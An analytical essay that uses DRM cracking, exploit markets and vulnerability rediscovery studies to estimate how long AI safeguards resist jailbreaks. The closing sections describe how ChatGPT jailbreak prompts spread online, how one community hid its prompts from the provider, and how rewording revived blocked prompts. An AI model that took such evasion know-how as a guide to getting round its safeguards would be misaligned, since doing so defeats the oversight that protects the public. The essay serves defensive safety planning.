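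Reporters write about records, so a list like this overrepresents very fast and very slow cracks. It still shows that Denuvo's protection never had one typical lifetime, and an average over the whole period would have been a poor forecast in almost any year. Crack times fell as crackers learned the current version and rose again when the company changed it. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes a new layer of obfuscation, added around 2018, that made crackers work for weeks or months on a single game until they caught up in 2019.

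Some of the fastest breaks resulted mostly from how the games were released, rather than from weak copy protection. Crackers got Hitman 2 early because some customers who had preordered it could already play it. Rage 2 went on sale in two online stores in 2019, but only one store's version had Denuvo, so pirates used the other. The publisher dropped Denuvo two days later. An AI company that offers the same model through several partners has a similar problem if one of them applies weaker safeguards.

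Between 2020 and 2025, most Denuvo games stayed uncracked. Tom's Hardware found that apparently only two people were working on cracking Denuvo in those years, first Empress and then voices38, both pseudonymous. Empress took donations, typically asked for $500 to crack a game, and let followers vote on the next one. In late 2025 Empress announced their retirement. According to a statement that circulated among followers, the reasons were poor health and disillusionment with the piracy scene.

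The long hold times of those years therefore depended on how few people were cracking Denuvo as well as on how strong it was. Denuvo itself probably kept that number small, because cracking it took rare skill and a lot of free time. But when only two people are attacking a protection, hold times can drop sharply as soon as a third starts.

### The bypass that worked on almost everything

In December 2025 a collective called MKDev released a demonstration of a Denuvo bypass on the game Persona 5 Royal, with documents explaining it. The method used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath Windows and can return false results to Denuvo's checks. Because the method targeted Denuvo rather than a particular game, other people could apply it to many games. A group called DenuvOwO became one of the most prominent to do so.

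Crack times fell immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Resident Evil Requiem was cracked within an hour of release, and TechSpot reports that the list of uncracked games was shrinking by the day. By April 2026, a popular cracking forum listed every Denuvo game as cracked or bypassed except those for virtual reality (VR) headsets, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games*. That was about four months after the initial demonstration.

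This is the closest thing in the Denuvo record to a universal jailbreak. While crackers worked game by game, each release had its own protected period before the first break. Once a general method existed, the next game had almost no protected time, and how long protection lasted depended only on the method. A provider with a good record against narrow jailbreaks could face the same sudden change, with little warning from that record.

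To use the bypass, people had to switch off important Windows security features and trust a stranger's program with full control of the computer. At first, the popular repackers, who compress cracked games and pass them on, refused to carry these releases. They changed their minds when later versions needed fewer risky settings. The method was already public, so how long it took to spread depended on inconvenience and fear.

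That left a demand for ordinary cracks, which voices38 met. On 22 May 2026 voices38 cracked Lego Batman on its release day, which no one had done to a Denuvo game since Hitman 2. In early September, after a 21-day pause, voices38 released five cracks at once, as Sobiraj reported in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich* (2026). InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) counts six games in a day because it includes Far Cry 5, cracked by the returning 0xZeOn.

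Irdeto, which has owned Denuvo since 2018, said at the end of March that it was preparing updated versions. It also promised that its software, unlike the bypass, would not run beneath Windows.

### What the lawsuit changed

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court in California over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on a US law against breaking digital locks. It asked for damages and an order also covering future games. Van der Sar knows of no earlier case in which Denuvo sued a cracker in a US court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). voices38 replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal" (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026).

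The first visible effect of the suit was on people Denuvo had not named in it. On 27 September, 13 days after the filing, word spread that DenuvOwO had disbanded because of the suit. The group had cracked more than 60 major titles, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026). The evidence that the suit was the reason is thin, since it comes from one member's message, which others passed around. A user on one forum suspected that every DenuvOwO release contained the source code, which would make it fairly easy for somebody else to take over.

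Soon after DenuvOwO's exit, PlayGround.ru's *У Irdeto опять проблемы* reported that ARTIFACT had returned after several weeks away with a bypass for a new Final Fantasy game. ARTIFACT then bypassed Phantom Blade Zero, which went on sale on 29 October, and PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом защиты Denuvo для Phantom Blade Zero* announced that release-day cracks were back. They had stopped for about a month. The suit may not explain that whole gap, because a release-day bypass can only appear when a suitable game comes out.

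The suit didn't stop voices38 either. voices38 released a crack of Atomfall in October and a full crack of Phantom Blade Zero less than a month after that game's release, according to PlayGround.ru's *Хакер voices38 взломал Phantom Blade Zero* (2026). voices38 was quiet for some weeks after the filing, but had also taken three weeks off shortly before it, so the pause is weak evidence that the suit had an effect.

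Denuvo has also had little success identifying the cracker voices38. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* describes what the company got from three platforms in late October. Discord had only a deleted username and no email address. Reddit refused and filed eleven objections. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, handed over records for seven accounts, whose billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. Someone had deleted one of those accounts on the day the court approved the requests. In November Denuvo asked for another 90 days.

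After the much heavier police raids of December 2001, one group was back within five days. Groups come and go even without raids. Of the 3,164 groups active between 2003 and 2009, most lasted no more than two months. Members also regroup under new names. Reloaded, for example, began in June 2004 with former members of another group, DEViANCE.

A lawsuit in which nobody has been identified may therefore have removed a leading group for longer than some raids did. I would give the difference little weight, because DenuvOwO worked on one product, while the scene covered everything from films to office software.

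The timing of enforcement probably matters more, because crackers are hard to replace only while few people have their skills. In 2023, when hardly anyone else could crack Denuvo, losing Empress might have protected new games for months. By September 2026 the method was public and several people could use it. An AI company that bans a jailbreaker after the prompt has spread has the same problem, because other people can already use the prompt.

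### Consoles and iPhones

Game consoles have often held out longer than PC games, partly because the maker controls both the hardware and the software. Sony began selling the PlayStation 3 in November 2006, and owners had no practical way to run copied games until August 2010, when a plug-in device appeared. That December, the hacker group fail0verflow argued that the delay did not prove the console's security was strong, because Sony had originally let owners install Linux and skilled hobbyists had little reason to attack the console until Sony withdrew that option.

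No public method for running copied games on Microsoft's Xbox One appeared for more than ten years after the console went on sale in November 2013. Its design was strong, and from 2016 Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which gave hobbyists one less reason to attack it. An AI provider could similarly give vetted researchers a legitimate way to do some of what they would otherwise need a jailbreak for.

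The copy protection on Nintendo's Switch lasted about 13 months. The console went on sale in March 2017, and in April 2018 researchers published a flaw in its main chip that Nintendo could not repair in consoles already sold. Programmers also began writing emulators, which imitate the console on a PC, within a year of its launch. The emulators could sometimes run new games within days of the games' release.

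The iPhone is a better comparison for hosted models because Apple can fix flaws in phones it has already sold. Jailbreaking an iPhone means removing Apple's limits on what software it can run. Hobbyists first did this in July 2007, within weeks of the phone going on sale. In May 2020, a team released a jailbreak called unc0ver three days after Apple published iOS 13.5, then the current version of the iPhone's operating system. On 1 June, nine days after the jailbreak came out, Apple fixed the flaw that unc0ver exploited.

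Public jailbreaks later became rarer. After iOS 15 came out in September 2021, owners of newer iPhones waited more than a year for one, and it worked only on early versions that Apple had already replaced. Apple had made the phone much harder to attack. Over the same period, private buyers also came to pay a great deal for the flaws that a jailbreak needs, which gave people who found them a reason to keep quiet. The public record doesn't show how much each cause contributed. If jailbreaks of AI models start to sell for similar amounts, a long gap between public ones could mean that safeguards have improved or that people have started selling what they find.

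### Games without a crack date

When a game stays uncracked, it is hard to tell whether its protection is strong or crackers made little effort. Just Cause 3 was still uncracked in January 2017, when crackers were breaking newer games in days. TorrentFreak suggested that CPY might not have bothered with it. The VR games still uncracked in April 2026 raise the same doubt, because they have a smaller audience and may have attracted less effort.

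Leaving such games out of the data creates a different error. Suppose that crackers break six of ten games after an average of 20 days, and the other four are still uncracked after a year. Averaging only the six makes the protection look weak. Counting the other four as successes makes it look strong, even if nobody tried to crack them. To tell whether a game resisted attempts or was ignored, a researcher would need to know how many hours people had spent trying to crack it, and crackers don't publish that.

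A late crack date can also mean that nobody got round to the game sooner. Half of the 26 games in Denuvo's complaint came out in 2021 or earlier. The list includes Hogwarts Legacy, which Empress had already cracked in 2023, so treating the release by voices38 as the first crack would overstate how long the protection lasted by years. Because a cracker can keep a working crack private, every figure in the record is an upper limit on the true time to first break.

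### What a crack costs a publisher

Denuvo's customers can accept a crack as long as it comes late. The company told reporters in 2017 that it aims to protect the first sales period, when a game makes most of its money. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied how much that protection is worth, using 86 games that used Denuvo on Steam between 2014 and 2022, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

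Simply comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games could mislead. If crackers targeted the most popular titles, those titles would sell differently with or without a crack. An ideal experiment would assign crack dates at random. Volckmann argues that the real dates are close enough to random, after finding that facts about a game, such as its review scores, did not help predict whether or when it would be cracked. If so, a game cracked in its second week and one cracked in its tenth differ mainly in luck, and the second game's sales show roughly what the first would have earned without a crack.

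Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts. Only people with the game on their Steam account can review it there. If a fairly steady share of buyers write reviews, the number of new reviews each week should rise and fall with sales. Player counts are a second signal because they mostly exclude people running pirated copies.

A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. When Denuvo held for at least twelve weeks, the loss was close to zero, so protection beyond that point was worth almost nothing. For a hypothetical game that would otherwise earn $100 million, delaying the crack from the first week until after the sixth would reduce the loss from about $20 million to about $5 million.

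Press reports differ on the overall average. Slashdot gives 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks, which matches the study's summary. The weekly figures are more useful because an average mixes early cracks with late ones.

The weakest part of the study is probably its use of review counts to estimate revenue. The share of buyers who write a review varies between games and can change after a controversy, often one about Denuvo itself. A review also counts the same whether the buyer paid full price or waited for a sale. These errors mostly add noise if they are unrelated to crack dates, but they would bias the result if a crack itself changes the share of buyers who leave reviews.

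There are also reasons to doubt the lottery explanation. Empress let followers vote on the next target, which would favour games that many people wanted. Crack times also cluster by period, with fast cracks common from 2017 to 2019 and rare afterwards, so comparing early and late cracks partly means comparing different years. And finding no pattern among 86 games is limited evidence, because a modest pattern could easily go unnoticed in a group that small.

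The study also compares protected games with each other. It doesn't show whether a publisher earns more with Denuvo than without DRM, because it leaves out the fees, the performance complaints and the customers who refuse to buy protected games. Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove Denuvo after about three months and lose very little. InternetUA reports that companies such as Square Enix already often remove it after half a year to save on the licence.

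### What a delay is worth for an AI model

Unlike game sales, the danger from a model's capabilities doesn't necessarily fall off soon after release. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon are about as dangerous in a model's second year as in its first week. If the danger stays constant for 52 weeks and a safeguard holds for the first twelve, the safeguard covers 23% of the dangerous period, whereas twelve weeks of copy protection would save nearly all the revenue that a game could lose to piracy.

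A jailbreak also stops adding much danger once a weaker model, or one that anyone can download, gives the same help. A provider should therefore estimate how long its lead over such models will last, and judge a safeguard by how much of that time it covers. A safeguard that holds for three months covers all of a three-month lead but only a twelfth of a three-year lead. If the model is hosted, the provider can also repair a broken safeguard and restore protection for the rest of the lead.

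Private breaks also matter much more for AI than for copy protection. A crack that one person keeps private costs the publisher at most one sale, so lost revenue should be measured from the first public crack. But a single private jailbreak could be enough for a serious attack. For the most dangerous capabilities, the date that matters is when the first malicious user gets past the safeguards, and nobody is likely to announce it.

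## Vulnerability records and exploit prices

People who hold secret exploits rarely announce them either, but researchers can still study them. One group of exploit developers let outsiders examine its private collection, antivirus records show when attackers began using certain flaws, and brokers publish the prices they will pay. This evidence is about ordinary software, but it gives some idea of how long a break can last when it is kept secret.

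### Who pays for a flaw

Someone who finds a serious software flaw can sell it to several kinds of buyer. The software's maker may pay a bug bounty and then fix the flaw. Google paid about $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to ForkLog, and in 2022 it paid a record $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws. Researchers can also sell a flaw to the Zero Day Initiative, which reports it to the maker.

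Brokers such as Zerodium and Crowdfense generally pay more because they don't tell the maker about the flaw. They resell exploits to clients such as governments, whose intelligence and police agencies use them to get into targets' devices. Criminals have their own markets, where most exploits use flaws that are already public and work only on devices without the patch.

A secret exploit loses value as more people use it, because each attack gives someone a chance to notice it and report the flaw. The patch then protects everyone who installs it. In April 2026 a seller advertised an iPhone exploit for $17,000 to a single buyer or $900 to $3,000 to several, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). These prices are very low for an iPhone exploit, so it may not have worked, but the seller still asked at least five times as much for exclusive access.

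### How long a secret exploit lasts

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examines a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits belonged to a group identified only by the alias BUSBY. Over half of the flaws they exploited were still publicly unknown in March 2016.

Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis on 127 exploits to estimate how long they last. This method accounts for exploits that were still secret when the study ended. Leaving those out would be the same kind of error as averaging only the games that crackers have broken. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

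The developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so a few weeks of work could produce an exploit that lasted for years. Neither the type of flaw nor the affected system reliably predicted which exploits would last, though the sample may have been too small to show a pattern. Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, possibly because the sellers had other customers.

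BUSBY's collection is not a random sample, because the group kept flaws that were useful for attacks. In *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, the slides for a talk on the study, Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. The study also measured each lifetime until the flaw became public, so an exploit still counted as secret if another government had found the same flaw and kept quiet.

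Exploits that attackers are already using seem to become known sooner. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras looked for zero-day attacks, which begin before anyone discloses the flaw they exploit. They started with flaws that were already public and used antivirus records to identify malicious files that exploited them. They then searched the download history of 11 million computers to see whether each file had appeared before its flaw became public, as *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains.

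Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* reports 18 flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose about 100,000-fold.

The method misses any attack whose flaw never became public, so 312 days is probably too short for zero-day attacks in general. The gap between 312 days and 6.9 years also reflects two very different samples. But it makes sense that an exploit in use would have a shorter life than one in storage.

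The ten-month figure is more relevant to jailbreaks of hosted models, because these leave traces in the provider's logs. A provider that searches those logs well should find jailbreaks sooner than that. A private jailbreak of an open-weight model could last as long as people keep using that model.

### How often two people find the same flaw

A company that pays for reports of flaws hopes to repair some that attackers already have. Its success depends on rediscovery, which occurs when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already holds. Governments also have to consider rediscovery when they decide whether to keep a flaw secret, since an enemy might find it too.

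In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris searched the records of four software projects for flaws that at least two independent parties had reported. They counted only severe flaws, except in OpenSSL, a small encryption library, where they also counted flaws of medium severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
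| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The true rediscovery rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. Records can also omit rediscoveries that were reported. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

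Ablon and Bogart found much less overlap. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the private collection. Over 90 days the figure was under 1%, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months. The overlap in the RAND data reached 40% over the full 14 years, so a rediscovery rate is hard to interpret unless the period is stated.

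The two studies differ mainly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two parties who reported to the maker, including the maker's own staff and its automated testing system. Ablon and Bogart counted a match only when the public found a flaw that one private group already had. That group may also have searched differently. Many public researchers use automated tools that feed random data into a program until it crashes, and these tools often find different flaws from those an expert finds by reading the code.

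The RAND sample was also small, at 127 exploits or about nine a year, so one or two extra matches could change a yearly rate considerably. Herr and colleagues had far more data but had to correct it. Their first version included duplicates that Google's testing system had filed automatically, and the revision lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

An AI company can use the higher figures to estimate how many duplicate reports its bounty will attract, but the RAND figure is a better guide to how many of the attackers' secret jailbreaks the bounty will uncover. If attackers held 100 secret vulnerabilities like those in BUSBY's collection, the public would find only about six of them in a year. Jailbreaks may be easier to catch by accident, because a repair can also block some variants of a reported prompt, so a bounty hunter doesn't have to find the exact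 prompt that an attacker is using.

### Whether repairs use up the supply

If a program has a limited number of flaws, fixing each one should make the next harder to find. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested whether software improves with age in this way, using OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security.

"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" covers 15 versions of OpenBSD released over seven and a half years. About 61% of the lines in the final version predated the study and had not changed since. This old code accounted for 62% of the reported flaws, and people reported flaws in it less often over time.

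In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure, but newer code was not necessarily better than older code. The improvement seems to have come more from repairing existing code than from developers learning to avoid mistakes.

A fall in reports can also mean that people have stopped looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) studied 292 reports of flaws in Mozilla's software, and smaller numbers for two web server programs, in *Software Security Economics*. For Mozilla and one of the others, the number of repairs rose and fell with the number of people making them. Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. A constant rate would suggest that the supply of flaws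 is so large that finding and patching them does little long-term good.

It is unclear whether the supply of jailbreaks for an AI model could run out. The number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, but many may exploit the same few weaknesses, and in that case a company could repair most of those weaknesses. Anthropic's hope that repairs will accumulate depends on something like this being true.

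The OpenBSD result also depended on old code staying in place for years. AI companies replace their models much more often, and a new model may have new weaknesses as well as any it inherits. A classifier that a company keeps and improves across several models is closer to OpenBSD's old code. To test for depletion, the company could leave one safeguard unchanged apart from repairs, pay a steady number of people to attack it, and see whether the time between discoveries of new universal jailbreaks increases.

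### What the price of a phone exploit measures

Prices offer another way to tell whether a target is getting harder to break. In 2015 Zerodium became one of the first brokers to publish a price list, according to *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools*. These are the highest advertised offers for phone exploits since then:

| Year | Broker | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million |
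| 2018 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $3 million |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Android | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android | $5 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any smartphone | $20 million |

The top offers are for exploits that take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. Crowdfense's prices were still current in early 2026, when TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compared several brokers' lists. Crowdfense's highest offer for an iPhone exploit had more than doubled since 2018.

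Phones did get harder to attack over this period. An attacker now generally needs to chain several flaws, each of which might once have sold for a high price on its own. When Zerodium's Android price passed its iPhone price in 2019, CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's security might have been improving faster. But demand from governments also grew, and prices alone aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed to the rise.

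Comparing prices across products gives a better idea of how much difficulty adds to the price. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet device, such as a company firewall. TrendAI considers such exploits badly underpriced, because one can get an attacker into hundreds of organisations. If prices depended only on what an exploit lets the buyer do, we would expect a much smaller gap between the prices of firewall and phone exploits. Scarcity probably explains much of the difference. Ablon and Bogart likewise concluded that the labour of writing an exploit is only a minor part of its cost.

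All the prices in the table are offers, and actual sales are secret. CPO Magazine suggests that Operation Zero, which sells to Russian and Middle Eastern clients, may never have intended to pay close to $20 million. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, claimed that rivals were probably paying more than their public lists suggested, according to SecurityWeek. Earlier evidence gives his claim some support. blkstone (2017), in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, quotes a passage in which a research firm told RAND that its prices were three to five times Zerodium's. The lists are more useful for comparing targets than for estimating what anyone earns.

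### Inside a criminal market

Criminals pay far less, mainly because they buy exploits for flaws that are already public. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian online market, called RuMarket in the study. Allodi could then read its advertisements and discussions from 2010 to 2017. In the sample, 22 sellers offered 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software.

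Exploit packages cost between $100 and $8,000. Exploits for sale on their own had a median price of $3,000 per package. Exploit kits, which are web servers that attack people who visit them, had a median price of $400, usually for a rental of a few weeks. The owner kept the kit running and updated its exploits, so customers needed little skill. Kit prices fell over the years.

Advertised exploits lost value with age, but much faster for some software than for others. Allodi's model implies that the price fell by about 60% each time the age of the flaw doubled for Oracle's Java, but by only about 5% for Microsoft products. The Java figure rests on five exploits, though a plausible reason for the gap is that Microsoft flaws stayed unpatched on people's computers for longer. The market's administrators stopped one seller from charging $3,000 for a Windows exploit because it was about to become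 public.

Sellers offered half of the stand-alone exploits more than 75 days after the flaws they used became public, although this delay shrank by roughly 30% a year. Cheaper packages were more likely to contain exploits that the security company Symantec had detected in mass attacks. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with low prices helping attacks spread.

Allodi counted only exploits that sellers identified by a public catalogue number, and would have had to buy them to confirm that they worked. The market also provided almost no information about zero-days, so its prices are a poor guide to what criminals would pay for a zero-day.

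The clearest public price for an AI jailbreak is Anthropic's bounty of up to $26,000. That is more than three times the highest price on RuMarket, but the top offer for an iPhone exploit is about 270 times the maximum bounty. The Crowdfense prices that TrendAI lists cover exploits for phones, computers, network devices and business software, but not AI jailbreaks.

A bounty is a poor measure of what a secret jailbreak would sell for. TrendAI compared Crowdfense's offers with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest whose organisers report the winning exploits to the products' makers. Crowdfense offered about two to five times as much for home routers and 20 to 40 times as much for phones. Applying those multiples to Anthropic's largest bounty gives a range of $52,000 to about $1 million, which is too wide to be much use.

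I expect jailbreaks of hosted models to sell for much less than phone exploits, because few buyers would risk a large sum on a prompt that might stop working within days. Sellers might do better to copy the exploit kits by renting out access to a jailbroken model and replacing the prompt whenever it fails. This would also hide the prompt from customers, who could otherwise copy and resell it. A high price for a jailbreak would therefore be good evidence that it is scarce, but a low price could just mean that buyers expect it to be fixed quickly.

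### Faster attacks and more duplicates in 2026

Attackers have become much faster since these studies. Google's security researchers found that in 2018 the first attack came an average of 63 days after a patch was released. By 2024 the average was minus one day, and they estimate minus seven for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that the first attack came before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) calls such early attacks routine, but the average can be misleading because a few flaws exploited months before a patch can outweigh many exploited after one.

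Attackers exploited 0.8% of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. The number of severe flaws they exploited rose from 71 to 146 in a year. The median time before the US government added an exploited flaw to its official list fell from 8.5 days to five.

AI has made it easier to turn a published flaw into an attack. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter from a venture capital firm, describes a case from the end of August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents wrote the exploits and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign used a cheap open-weight model and reached 395 organisations in 48 countries.

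Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the published details. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the patch was public. Exploit developers told RAND in 2017 that a hint about where to look was enough for an experienced person, and many more people can now use such a hint.

Repairs have not kept up. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's report covered in Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026). Hosted models avoid this delay.

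AI is also changing which flaws people find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI has measurably affected the pace of both discovery and attack. Kovacs (2026), writing about the same research in *Google*, notes that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine.

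Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said the Linux kernel's security team received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. The team had also begun to get duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, was calling the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to the project's new guidance, different researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). The project now tells people to report such bugs in public, since there is little point in keeping them secret when several people already know about them (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*).

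The rediscovery rates from 2017 are therefore probably too low for any flaw that current AI tools can find. Jailbreaks may also come to be rediscovered more often than those rates suggest if attackers and providers search for them with similar tools. More attackers would then know any given jailbreak, but the provider would also be more likely to find it first. Jailbreaks that take unusual human skill to find might still stay secret for years, and a provider that relied on automated searches would probably miss them.

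## Measurements of how jailbreaks spread online

Researchers have little data on jailbreaks that people keep secret, but many people post theirs where anyone can copy them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the first systematic collection of these posts, covering December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2023.

### How the first count worked

The researchers collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Discord is a chat service. People join its servers through an invitation link, although a public directory listed these six.

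Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels. On Reddit, for example, they took posts tagged "Jailbreak" and checked the extracted text by hand. This gave 1,405 jailbreaks, about 9% of the prompts collected. Three people independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, which shows that people can recognise a jailbreak by reading it. However, a tag only indicates what the poster hoped the prompt would do.

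The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by wording. They compared every pair, linked those with a similarity score above a set threshold, and ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting network. It found 131 clusters, which the study calls "communities". "Families" is a clearer name because the clusters are made up of similar texts, not people.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families in two places over 42 days. The 11 largest families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work, but their tests only weakly support this. Prompts from the large families succeeded 69% of the time on an early version of GPT-3.5, compared with 64% for a sample from the smaller ones. A family with more posts will also tend to have a longer gap between its first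 and last post, whatever the reason for its popularity.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one. Another 28 accounts refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its jailbreaks from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

If none of their prompts overlapped, those 28 accounts produced about 250 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, or 18%. A provider that banned all of them would therefore have left most of the public supply in place. The bans might still have slowed the improvement of the best prompts, but the study didn't measure that.

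### From forums to websites

The earliest recorded jailbreak family appeared on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. About a month later, variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord. Families tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord.

A jailbreak posted on r/ChatGPT had almost no spread lag, because the forum had 2.3 million accounts at the time. The 23 days measure a later step, from the forums to sites where people could look up a ready-made prompt without following them. A provider that waited for a jailbreak to appear on those sites would usually have been weeks late.

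Cracked games travel from private servers to public sites within minutes or hours, and nearly always in that direction. The jailbreaks of 2023 had no fixed route, since some started on public sites and others on Discord. People also edited jailbreaks as they passed them on, so the researchers found families of prompts, whereas every copy of a crack is the same file.

The route was already changing before the study ended. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for 62% to 100% of the jailbreaks shared each month. From September, websites accounted for more than 75%. Two of the newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT, one of the prompt-sharing websites, so there was no spread from a forum to measure. Users had also begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service. The 23-day average is therefore a poor forecast for later jailbreaks.

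### The family that stayed on Discord

One large family, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the posts and comments, the researchers found people explicitly asking others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The family was recorded over 159 days, and for about the first two thirds of that time it appeared only on Discord.

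Release groups also want to keep their work off public sites but rarely manage it for long. One reason may be that their couriers earn credits for moving files, while nobody on these Discord servers seems to have earned anything comparable for passing on a prompt. A crack keeps working however many people have it, but a provider can block a jailbreak it has seen, so everyone who used Anarchy, much like the owners of a secret exploit, had a reason to keep quiet that release groups don't have.

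Anarchy is a single case, and one that researchers were able to find. They read the requests for silence because they had joined the server, as a provider could have done. A group that shared its prompts only in private messages would not appear in the data, so the 142 days cannot be used to estimate the longest time a group can keep a jailbreak secret.

### Online, working and in use

The study's most quoted figure is that one jailbreak stayed online for more than 240 days. It was the earliest of five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a post can stay up after its prompt stops working, so the figure doesn't measure how long the models were vulnerable to the jailbreak.

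Shen and colleagues tested how long jailbreaks kept working by running them on three versions of GPT-3.5 released at different times. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions, asking every question five times. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large families: average success | Large families: best prompt | Smaller families: average success | Smaller families: best prompt |
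|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Most jailbreaks survived the June update and failed on the November version. If the family from January followed this pattern, it worked for at least five months and at most ten. Three tests in a year can't narrow the range further. Three prompts from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November, and two of them came from Discord. We would expect this if obscurity protects a jailbreak, though three prompts is a very small sample.

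The November version also refused to do simple arithmetic when the question included one of the old jailbreaks. The researchers therefore suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the question. Small changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. The update had blocked particular prompts much more effectively than the methods behind them, and a method can have a far longer exposure window than any one prompt that uses it.

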